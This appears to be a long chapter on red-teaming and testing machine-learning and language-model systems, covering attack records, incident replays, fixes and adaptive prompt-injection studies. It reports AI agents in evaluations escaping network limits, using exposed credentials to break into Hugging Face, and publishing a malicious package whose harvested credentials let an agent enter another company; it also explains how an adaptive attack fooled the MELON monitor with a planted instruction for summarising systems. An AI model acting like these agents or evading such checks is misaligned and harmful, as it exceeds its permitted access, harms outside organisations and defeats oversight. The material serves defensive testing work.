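Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, went back to cases that people had presented as real attacks. They took most of them from ATLAS and added some well-known research. For a case to count as real, it had to happen outside academia, and somebody had to intend harm. Few of the eight cases they examined meet that standard:

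| Type of case | Cases |
|---|---|
| Academic demonstrations | Copying a translation model; wearing a printed patch on a hat to defeat face recognition; playing a sound to fool a voice-based login |
| Weaknesses that outsiders found and reported | Getting malware past Cylance's detector; getting spam past Proofpoint's filter; a face-recognition company's exposed data and code |
| Fraud | Criminals passing a Chinese tax office's face check |
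| Alleged copying by a competitor | Google's claim that Microsoft's Bing copied its search results |

The tax fraud is the clearest case of a malicious attack. The criminals stole photographs, turned them into fake videos that passed the face check, and took $77 million by billing the government under other people's identities. Raff and colleagues argue that the tax office could have prevented much of this without a better model, for example by registering people in person and issuing each one a cryptographic key. In the Bing case, Microsoft denied the claim, and neither the alleged copying nor its detection required machine learning.

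Raff and colleagues also argue that an attacker with white-box access usually has an easier option. Someone who can secretly alter a medical scan so that a model sees cancer could more easily change the diagnosis in the patient's record. Malware authors can disguise a file with a common packing tool without searching for adversarial changes.

Raff and colleagues left out attacks that people carried out entirely by hand, such as the one on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was soon producing racist tweets. That makes sense if the question is whether a company should pay for a more robust model, but it is unhelpful for judging a library, because attacks by ordinary users are the kind a library might miss. The review is also from 2023, before ATLAS added most of its material on agents.

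Even by the paper's argument, the payment company has reason to keep testing. Raff and colleagues single out banks and other financial institutions as exceptions because a successful attacker can make so much money. They also expect adversarial attacks to eventually become an attacker's cheapest option if a company fixes all its other weaknesses.

### Two replies from the testers

People can't report attacks they don't notice, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence that adversarial attacks are rare than it seems. A phishing page altered with the help of gradients may look like any other odd page. To prove how it was made, an investigator would probably need the attacker's code or a series of earlier attempts. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this point and call for research on how to recognise adversarial examples afterwards. However, the difficulty of recognising these attacks doesn't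 show that they are common.

The other reply is that a worst-case test sets a limit on what weaker attackers can do. Let S be the set of changes that the test allows, and T the changes that a simpler attacker would consider. If everything in T is also in S, then

max L(x + δ, y) over T ≤ max L(x + δ, y) over S

where L is the model's loss, as before. If a perfect search of S fools the model on only 5% of inputs, no attacker who stays within S can do better, with or without gradients.

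The inequality is correct, but it depends on two conditions that often fail. First, the search has to be close to perfect, and AttackBench found that even good implementations miss some of the smallest changes. Second, the simpler attacker has to stay within S. The payment company's team could prove that no cut of up to a quarter gets the $400 order past the classifier, but S does not include splitting the order into three. Similarly, a phisher who redraws a bank's logo changes many pixels by a large amount, far outside the budget of a typical image attack.

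Gradients can still save time. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) says that an attacker could run much the same search without them by trying random changes and keeping the best. The paper assumes this and doesn't show that any attacker does it. If the assumption is right, testers have a good reason to keep gradient attacks in the test plan, but not to count them as coverage of recorded attacks.

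### Attacks on AI and attacks that use AI

Reports on "AI threats" often mix attacks on AI systems with attacks that use AI against something else. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, covered attacks on AI systems in its September 2026 report, including prompt injection against coding assistants and malicious add-ons for agents. MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, also covers attacks on AI systems. Both are relevant to a team whose assistant reads text from strangers and calls tools.

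Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it had banned and most of Google's threat tracker cover people who used AI against ordinary systems, not against machine learning systems. If a criminal gets a chatbot to write a convincing phishing email, the victim is the person who opens it, and no test of the ticket assistant would have helped. The chatbot's developer still has a reason to care, because the criminal may have needed a jailbreak to get the email written.

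OWASP has also published a comparison of human-guided and autonomous AI in attacks on live targets. Both reduced, but did not eliminate, the expertise an attacker needs. This finding helps a company estimate how many people might attack it, but doesn't identify the weaknesses in the company's models.

Counting crimes committed with AI alongside attacks on AI systems can make a coverage figure misleading. Suppose a team finds ten recorded attacks on systems like its own, and its tests cover six of them, or 60%. If the team also counts 90 cases in which criminals used AI to write malware or emails, coverage falls to 6%, even though the tests have not changed.

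According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), OWASP's new ranking of risks for language-model applications gives 25% of the weight to data on 6,639 incidents and 75% to a vote by practitioners. The incidents come from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and they moved misinformation up two places even though voters had put it near the bottom. The 6,639 incidents are not a count of attacks, because a model can give a damaging wrong answer without anyone attacking it.

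Prompt injection stayed in first place, although few of the recorded incidents involved it. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which companies work so hard to stop prompt injection that few successful cases reach the databases. That is plausible, but people could use the same explanation to keep any risk at the top of a list. Counting failed attempts would be a better check. For example, the ticket company could record every ticket that contains an injected instruction, whether or not the assistant followed it.

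### The main incidents in OWASP's third-quarter roundup

OWASP also publishes a quarterly roundup of selected incidents. SC Media, in a summary produced with OWASP, picks out three from the edition for July to September 2026:

- **Agents that broke into Hugging Face.** OpenAI was evaluating AI agents when they got past the limits on their network access. They used exposed credentials and flaws in applications to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 servers, gained access to private repositories and more credentials, and reached connected systems.
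- **Two waves of self-spreading malware.** The malware infected software packages that developers download. It also made use of the configuration files of AI coding assistants, which gave it a way to keep running. The first wave reached more than 170 packages and two OpenAI employees' devices, and the attackers stole some credentials.
- **A Claude agent that published a malicious package.** During an evaluation, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 came across setup instructions that named a package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package to a public registry, and the package ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour. One of them was a security scanner, which exposed credentials that the agent used to enter a security company's infrastructure.

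These incidents depended mostly on credentials, packages and permissions, which were security concerns long before language models. None of the accounts begins with an outsider fooling a model. In the Hugging Face and Claude incidents, the AI agent was the intruder, and SC Media mentions no outside attacker directing it. The malware was closer to an attack on AI systems, but only where it used the coding assistants' files.

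### An incident replay

An incident replay measures how much of a recorded attack a team's tests would have covered. The team splits the incident into steps, preferably at points where the defender could have stopped the attack. As with techniques, a step counts as covered only if a test would attempt the same action and detect whether it succeeded.

The table makes this comparison for the three incidents. "Ready-made test" means something close to a packaged probe in a library such as garak. "Custom agent test" means the team runs its own agent in an isolated copy of its environment, with fake credentials and a private package registry, and watches what the agent does.

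| Incident | Step | Ready-made test | Custom agent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Exploit an internal package store to get past network limits | No | Yes |
| | Use exposed credentials | No | Yes |
| | Exploit flaws in applications | No | Yes |
| | Run code on production servers | No | Yes |
| | Access private repositories and credentials | No | Yes |
| | Reach connected systems | No | Yes |
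| Malware | Infect a software package | No | No |
| | Spread to other packages | No | No |
| | Reach developers' devices | No | No |
| | Steal credentials | No | No |
| | Use a coding assistant's configuration files to keep running | Possibly | Yes |
| Claude agent | Act on instructions that name a nonexistent package | Possibly | Yes |
| | Publish a malicious package | No | Yes |
| | Run on other organisations' systems | No | No |
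| | Collect credentials through a security scanner | No | No |
| | Use those credentials to enter another company | No | Yes |

Ready-made tests cover at most two of the 16 steps (12.5%) or, under a strict count, none. garak can check whether a model invents package names, but here the instructions supplied the name and the agent acted on it. Indirect injection probes could put an instruction in a configuration file, but they wouldn't help if the coding assistant's software ran a command from the file without using the model.

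The custom test covers ten steps, or about 63%. This coverage depends more on the team than on the library, because PyRIT could supply the loop and store the results, but the team would have to build the isolated environment and write detectors for each action. A "yes" means only that the test gives the agent an opportunity to misbehave and, as with prompts, one clean run is weak evidence that it won't.

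Both the marks and the divisions between steps are judgments. If the last three steps of the Hugging Face break-in were counted as one, the best result for ready-made tests would rise from 2/16 to 2/14, or 14%. Averaging the three incidents' separate scores gives 13%. The figure is low either way, which is more informative than the exact percentage.

Covered steps can be useful even when the figure is low, because an attacker may need every step to work. If a test had shown that the Claude agent would publish a package to satisfy a setup file, Anthropic could have blocked publishing, and nothing after that step would have happened. The team should look for steps like this, where a single failure ends the attack. Ordinary security tests, such as a search for exposed credentials, would cover some of the other steps without an AI attack library.

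The same method gives very different results for two of the older cases. To get past Proofpoint's filter, researchers read information the product added to emails, trained a copy of the model on it, and used the copy to design messages that fooled the original. Libraries have attacks for the last two steps, so coverage is two out of three. The tax fraud had four steps: stealing photographs, turning them into fake videos, passing the face check and submitting invoices. ART can alter a photograph to fool a face classifier, but the criminals didn't do that, so coverage is zero out of four. Libraries covered more of the researchers' attack than the criminals', as Apruzzese and colleagues would expect, but two cases can't establish a pattern.

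A replay is useful to the ticket team mainly for the new tests it suggests. The Hugging Face agents used credentials they found, so the team could put a fake administrator password in a ticket and see whether the assistant tries to use it. The Claude agent acted on instructions that pointed to something missing, so the team could write a ticket that refers to a nonexistent refund form and check whether the assistant makes one up and then treats it as approved. Neither test needs a clever prompt, and a search for better jailbreaks would be unlikely to produce either one.

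### Biases in the record

A replay can only use incidents that somebody noticed and made public. Quiet attacks, such as copying a model through its public interface, are harder to notice than noisy ones, such as malware that spreads through hundreds of packages. Suppose attackers carry out 100 noisy attacks and 1,000 quiet ones in a year, and companies detect half of the noisy attacks but only 1% of the quiet ones. The record would contain 50 noisy attacks and 10 quiet ones, so quiet attacks would make up 91% of all attacks but only 17% of recorded ones.

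Selective disclosure also distorts the record. Researchers publish their successes, as the Cylance and Proofpoint cases show, but a company that lost money because of a customer's cleverly worded ticket has little reason to announce it. OWASP's roundup is a selection of major incidents, so it can't be used to estimate how often each kind of attack happens.

Double counting can be just as serious. The two waves of malware could count as one campaign or two incidents. A database that counted each affected package and repository separately would have at least 275 entries (170 packages from the first wave, plus 32 Red Hat packages and 73 Microsoft repositories from the second), making attacks on packages look overwhelmingly common. Dates cause a smaller problem, because the malware spread in May and June but appears in the third-quarter roundup, which sorts incidents by report date. Someone who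 combined the roundup with a list arranged by attack date could easily count the malware twice.

Overlap between two lists can give a rough idea of what both have missed. If one list has n₁ incidents, another has n₂, and m appear on both, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

If two lists contain 40 and 30 incidents and have 12 in common, the estimated total is 100. Together the lists contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 are missing from both. This assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. In practice, famous incidents end up on every list, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so the true number missing is probably higher than 42.

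For ordinary computer networks, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense runs the Sightings project, which pools organisations' observations of ATT&CK techniques in real attacks. Pooling makes the results depend less on one company's customers or on what one victim chooses to publish, and a common format makes duplicate records easier to find. Pooling still misses attacks that no contributor detected. MITRE's incident-sharing website could do something similar for AI if enough companies used it and reported routine incidents as well as spectacular ones.

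In the meantime, a company's own records may be the best source it has. Whenever a cardholder disputes an order, the payment company learns about a fraud that its classifier missed. It could take the last 100 disputed orders, work out how each thief succeeded, and check which of those methods its tests cover. If 60 of the thieves split a large order into smaller ones and the team has no test for that, its tests cover at most 40% of those frauds, however many of ART's attacks it has run. The records will also miss some frauds, because some cardholders never notice small charges, and splitting an order makes each charge smaller.

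## Fixing weaknesses, retesting and keeping the library current

The payment company's team knows that a thief with a new account can get $400 of gift cards by splitting the order into three. The ticket team has a ticket that gets a $40 refund for someone who has bought nothing. Each team now has to reproduce its finding, decide how urgent it is, choose a fix, and check that the fix stops other attacks besides the one that prompted it.

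### Reproducing and rating a finding

The classifier always gives the same order the same score, so repeating the three orders once is enough. Varying them is more useful, since three orders of $175 also get through, and so do ten. The team should report the underlying weakness, which is that the classifier ignores an account's earlier orders. A developer who hears only about three orders of $133 might just block three equal orders in a row.

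The ticket team files its ticket 100 times, restoring the customer notes and records before each attempt, and gets nine refunds. It then deletes one sentence at a time to see which ones matter, making 33 attempts per deletion. Suppose the refunds stop when the team removes the sentence claiming that the assistant must issue a refund before it can close the ticket. If the true rate were still 9%, there would be only about a 4% chance of getting no refunds in 33 attempts, so that number is enough for a reasonable answer.

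To rate the findings by both harm and ease, the teams can estimate

expected loss = attempts × success rate × loss per success

The thief's method works every time and costs the company $400, but each attempt needs a stolen card. The refund ticket costs the company only $40 when it works, but the attacker needs only an email address, and 100 tickets would bring in $360 on average. An attacker who wrote a script to file 10,000 tickets could expect $36,000, so the refund ticket is probably the more urgent problem.

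This formula doesn't work well for leaked addresses, which have no obvious price. A company can decide in advance to prioritize any leak of another customer's details over small financial losses.

### Four kinds of fix

| Fix | Fraud classifier | Ticket assistant | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Use the total ordered in the past 24 hours in place of the order's amount | Train the model to ignore instructions that attackers plant in tickets | Data, staff time, and possible new errors elsewhere |
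| Input filter | Hold suspicious orders for review | Hold tickets that look like injections | Delays for honest customers |
| Narrower permissions | Limit what a new account can spend in a day | Let the refund tool pay only for orders the customer has paid for | Staff have to handle the exceptions |
| Removing a feature | Stop selling gift cards to new accounts | Stop the assistant from issuing refunds | Lost sales or slower service |

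Suppose the payment company retrains its classifier on daily totals and the weights stay the same. The thief's first order of $133 still scores 2.83, but the second brings the total to about $267 and scores 3.37, so the company blocks it. The thief can now get at most $175 of goods a day.

The fix also hurts some honest customers. Someone who opens an account and sends a friend two $100 presents the same day scores 3.1 on the second present. If this happens to 50 customers a month and the company would have made $15 from each, it loses $750. If five thieves a month get $175 each instead of $400, it saves $1,125. On these figures the fix is worth having, but only by $375 a month, and the company should check the figures against its own sales records.

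The fix would pass a retest that only repeats the three orders. But a thief who knows about the fix can open three accounts, place one order from each and get the full $400 again. The team could total orders by card and delivery address as well as by account. The thief would then need several cards and addresses, which makes the attack more expensive but still possible.

### When changing permissions beats changing the model

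The ticket company rents its language model, so it can't easily retrain the model. It could rewrite the assistant's instructions instead. If this reduces the attack's success rate from 9% to 1%, the expected loss from 100 tickets falls from $360 to $40. An attacker could bring the expected loss back to $360 by filing 900 tickets instead of 100.

Alternatively, the refund tool can check that the customer has paid for the order and hasn't already received a refund. Someone who hasn't bought anything then can't get a refund, however many tickets they file and whatever instructions the model sends to the tool. Staff will have to handle legitimate refunds that fail the check. If there are 20 of these a day and each takes three minutes, that adds an hour of work a day.

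Changing permissions is usually better when attackers can make repeated attempts with little effort and ordinary code can check the condition without interpreting text. It doesn't help when the reply itself is harmful, such as an insult or bad advice. It also leaves cases that require judgment. A real customer could still persuade the assistant to refund a parcel that arrived, because the order exists and the code can't check whether the complaint is true.

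Some experimental evidence supports putting the check in code. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, in which an attacking model learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked a secret. One that checked replies in application code before sending them leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter is easiest to write when the company knows exactly what the secret looks like. A customer's address is harder to filter because a reply can reveal it without quoting it.

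The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners likewise advise against giving AI agents broad access, especially to sensitive data. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems goes further and would remove any plugin, feature or stored credential that can't be justified. Automated attackers can examine obscure parts of a system that a human attacker would ignore.

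### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

A defence can pass every test in a library because its developers fitted it to those tests. Testers can check for this with an adaptive attack, which is designed or tuned against that particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

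The automated attacks repeat four steps: propose attacks, score the target's responses, select the most promising attempts, and use them to update the search. One version trains the attacking model during the search. Another keeps a varied collection of attacks and has a language model rewrite them, while a critic model scores each attempt from 1 to 10.

For eight of the defences, they used AgentDojo, the simulated office, bank, travel service and chat program. They attacked 80 of its scenarios, leaving out the bank, and measured the completion of ordinary tasks across the full set. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the results for seven of the eight were:

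| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text so that the model pays it more attention | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Filters out suspected injections | 26% | 94% | 72% |
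| Protect AI | Filters out suspected injections | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Filters out suspected injections | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspected injections | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard and MELON stopped the fixed attack completely, so a team that ran only that attack would have considered the problem solved. PIGuard also did best against the adaptive attack, but with it in place the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence. In the successful searches, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 46, depending on the defence, which anyone who can file tickets could manage.

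An attacker that knows how a defence works can adapt to it, as happened with MELON. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time asking it only to summarise the outside text. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the text must have caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. The attacking model, which knew how MELON worked, added a line telling any system that was only summarising the text to ignore the instructions. The agent then made the malicious call only in the first run, so MELON raised no alarm.

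The other defences did no better. MetaSecAlign, the eighth defence in the AgentDojo tests, is a model trained to resist injections. The fixed attack succeeded against it in 5% of scenarios and the adaptive attack in 96%. Attacks on two more trained defences, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, succeeded every time, and attacks on RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to block jailbreaks, succeeded 98% of the time. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key to repeat and treats an input as suspicious if the model doesn't repeat it. The attackers got past this check and made the main model perform their task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

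Part of the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks comes from the number of tries, so the gap doesn't measure overfitting alone. The fixed attack used a single template, while the adaptive search could make up to 800 queries per scenario and needed only one success. A fairer comparison would have repeated the fixed attack as often. The adaptive results still count against the defences, because a real attacker can also try again.

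Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences offered no improvement over an undefended model. That is right for Gemini 2.5 Pro but looks too strong for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting lowered the adaptive attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. The researchers expect a larger budget would have broken GPT-5 Mini as well, but they didn't test this. The fixed attack never succeeded against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, so a team that relied on it would have found nothing to fix.

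People were better attackers than the automated search. The researchers held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. But the best individual who tried all 29 also did better than the search, succeeding in 75%.

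### Adaptive tests in 2026

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tests seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, allowing up to 64 attempts at each. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of tasks, rising to 30.66% to 95.41% after the attacker revised them in response to the agent.

The fixed attacks also gave a misleading ranking of the agents' security. With the original injections, GPT-5.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.49%, compared with 0.59% for Kimi K2 and 2.05% for Sonnet 5. After the attacks were adapted, the rate rose to 65.23% for GPT-5.5 but only 30.66% for Sonnet 5, and Kimi K2 was the easiest to attack. A company that chose its model by replaying known injections could easily have picked a more vulnerable one.

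Attacks that change something, such as an account or an order, are more relevant to the ticket team than attacks that only alter the agent's answer. The first kind succeeded 7.9% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 91.41% against Kimi K2. The choice of model can matter a great deal, but 7.9% is still too high for an assistant that pays refunds without verification.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports results from November for Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in its tests. When another copy of the model attacked it, 13% of attacks succeeded within 150 queries and 34% at the full query budget. A team that reports a success rate from an adaptive test should also state the query budget.

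An adaptive test can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist injection, reports testing the method with an existing adaptive attack. In most configurations, the attack's reward stayed at zero, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper states that a failed search is not evidence of robustness, and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

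In *AutoDojo* (2026), the adaptive search sometimes scores lower than the fixed attack it started from, partly because its rules require a newly written injection. A team can avoid this by keeping the old attacks in the test and taking the best result for each scenario.

### Which attacks to hold back

The evidence on overfitting suggests that whoever builds a fix shouldn't see all the attacks that will test it. Holding back a random fifth of the prompts isn't enough, because if a library has 20 prompts for each strategy, the builder will still see about 16 of each. The fix can then pass even if it works only against strategies the builder already knows.

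*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why training on more attack examples may not improve a defence. An attacking model rewarded for each success tends to repeat one method that works, so a defence may gain very little from training on thousands of its attacks. The researchers also rewarded their attacker for using different strategies, and trained a defence called RETA on the results. RETA kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%. However, the researchers were testing their own defence, and most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also been reported to keep attack success rates near zero.

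RETA checks whether each action follows from the user's request, which it assumes is trustworthy. The ticket team couldn't use this check unchanged, because a stranger's ticket is both the request and the likely source of the attack.

He and colleagues also compared fixed and adaptive attacks on earlier defences. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the average worst-case success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. They measured the first figure on 420 cases and the second on 40 that they selected as vulnerable, so some of the increase may come from the choice of cases.

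The team should therefore hold back whole strategies. Two attacks belong to the same strategy if a defence could stop both by recognising the same feature. For example, tickets that describe a refund as a required step are one strategy, and tickets that imitate a message from the company's own system are another.

Suppose a fix stops every strategy the builder has seen but fails against a share q of all others. If the team holds back h strategies at random, the chance that at least one of them exposes the problem is

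1 − (1 − q)ʰ

With five held-back strategies, the team has a 97% chance of exposing a fix that fails against half of new strategies, but only a 67% chance if it fails against a fifth. Raising the second figure above 95% takes 14 strategies. Few teams have that many to spare, because every strategy they hold back is one the builder can't learn from. A workable rule is:

1. Group the attacks by strategy. Someone other than the builder picks at least five strategies at random and keeps them private.
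2. The builder uses the rest to develop the fix.
3. The tester runs the held-back attacks on the finished fix, then runs an adaptive attack with full knowledge of how the fix works.
4. If an attack succeeds, the builder gets to see it. The tester replaces that strategy with a new one before the next test.

The replacement in step 4 is needed because a builder who keeps revising a fix until it passes the same five strategies will eventually fit it to those as well. The calculation also assumes that the builder hasn't seen the held-back strategies elsewhere. Anyone can download a public library, and the developer of a rented model may have trained it on the library's prompts. Attacks that appeared after the builder finished, or that the team wrote itself, make a better test.

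The payment team can follow the same rule with fewer strategies. It might show the builder the attack that splits an order within one account, and hold back the attacks that spread orders over several accounts or several days.

### Keeping the test for later releases

After the fix, each team should keep its original attack as a regression test, which checks that an old weakness hasn't returned. The payment team can add the three orders to the tests that run whenever someone changes the classifier. One run is enough and takes less than a second.

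The refund check is also ordinary code, so the team needs only a few runs to confirm that it still rejects a refund for a customer who has bought nothing. But the team should keep counting how often the assistant requests the refund. If the provider updates the model and the rate rises, the assistant may have become easier to manipulate in ways the refund check doesn't cover.

Suppose the assistant normally requests the refund in 1% of attempts and the team wants to notice if the rate returns to 9%. The team could file the ticket 100 times before each release and investigate if the assistant requests the refund four or more times. At a true rate of 1%, this would cause a false alarm less than 2% of the time. At 9%, the team would miss the change less than 2% of the time.

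Such tests become expensive as they accumulate. With 50 old findings and 100 attempts for each, every release requires 5,000 runs. The team could run the tests that check ordinary code at every release, and the rest only when the model, its instructions or its tools change. To do this, the team must be able to tell when the provider has changed the model.

A garak scan before each release similarly checks for known weaknesses, but it is a poor substitute for having people search open-endedly for new ones. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) score the two separately in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which assesses how 12 AI companies plan to manage catastrophic risks. Most of the companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, so some may do more in practice.

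### How new attacks enter libraries

Before a team can test for an attack, somebody has to discover it, tell the affected developer or publish it, and turn it into working code with a detector. The library's maintainers then have to check the code and include it in a release, and the team has to install the update.

Mozilla's AI security team, 0DIN, pays researchers for new ways to manipulate AI systems and turns some of their findings into probes. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* announces a free scanner, built on garak, with 179 community probes in 35 families and six more from the bug bounty programme. Customers of the paid edition get nearly 500 probes for techniques 0DIN has not yet disclosed publicly.

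The free library has fewer than half as many probes as Mozilla reserves for paying customers, and the paid probes are newer. Mozilla promises to move more probes into the free library over time but doesn't say how long it takes to turn a technique into a probe or to make a paid probe free.

The delay means a team is always missing some published attacks. If researchers publish ten relevant techniques a month and each takes three months to reach the team's library, about 30 are missing at any time. If the team installs updates only every three months, each technique waits another month and a half on average, and the number missing rises to about 45. ATLAS's monthly releases can help a team notice missing techniques, but someone still has to write the tests for them.

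Some attacks never reach a library because their inventors don't release usable code. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that this made it hard to compare its method with earlier ones. The public attack it used as a baseline broke two of 80 scenarios, while its own method broke six within 25 queries. A team that relied on the public attack would therefore have missed some weaknesses that were fairly easy to find.

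Accepting every submission would leave library maintainers checking attacks that don't work. On 21 October 2026, developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a language for building websites. Hundreds of exploits that didn't work then appeared online. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), language models had generated them, and the security community had to check each one. Before reviewing a new attack, maintainers can ask the contributor to show that it succeeds against a deliberately weak target.

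### The case for and against publishing attacks

Both defenders and attackers can use a published attack. Nasr and colleagues accept that others could misuse their methods but argue that secrecy would be more dangerous, because developers would keep deploying defences that only appear to work. Their results support this, since most of the defences they broke had seemed almost perfect to their developers. Mozilla argues that keeping its tools private would make 0DIN slightly stronger and the rest of the internet weaker. Small companies without specialists benefit most from free tests and are also the least likely to pay Mozilla for early access.

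Recent experience with penetration-testing frameworks casts doubt on the common defence that attack libraries contain only known attacks and so give criminals nothing new. These frameworks find and exploit weaknesses in ordinary computer systems. In July 2026 an anonymous developer released one called ARTEX, which uses language models to plan and carry out an intrusion. The developer said it was only for authorised tests.

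The FBI found that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. The FBI also said that ARTEX let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks.

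Google's November report describes several groups using frameworks of this kind in live intrusions, and CISA issued its own warning on 30 November. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes CISA as saying that these tools "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" attackers use. They let attackers work faster and against more targets. So packaging known attacks can do considerable harm even if it adds no new technique.

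Anyone who publishes an attack should assume that they can't withdraw it. ARTEX's developer took the code down in October, but other people already had copies. In late November the security company Infrawatch counted more than 130 variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026).

ARTEX is only partly comparable to machine-learning attack libraries. It can run a whole intrusion against many kinds of exposed system, and the weaknesses it exploits are common. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists default passwords and badly configured servers among them. ART's attacks would be far less useful to the card thief, who would have to adapt them to payment records and would still do better by splitting the order. Tools that automatically rewrite prompts until one gets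 past a chatbot's safeguards are closer to ARTEX, because they work on many targets with little adjustment.

Publishing a test seems easiest to justify when defenders can run it and act on the results. Someone who finds a weakness can tell the affected developer first and agree on a date for publishing the test. This works fairly well when the provider hosts the model and can update it for every customer at once, but less well when people have downloaded the model, because nobody can make them replace their copies.

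It is also hard to show that library testing has prevented a real attack, because a team may fix a weakness that no attacker would have tried to exploit. Mozilla says that its six bounty probes represent techniques that worked against production systems, but it doesn't describe a case where the scanner prevented an attack.

The payment company could collect better evidence by keeping the old classifier running in the background after it installs the new one. When the new version blocks an order that the old one would have approved, the company can ask the cardholder whether they placed it. Each order the cardholder didn't place is a fraud that the fix stopped.
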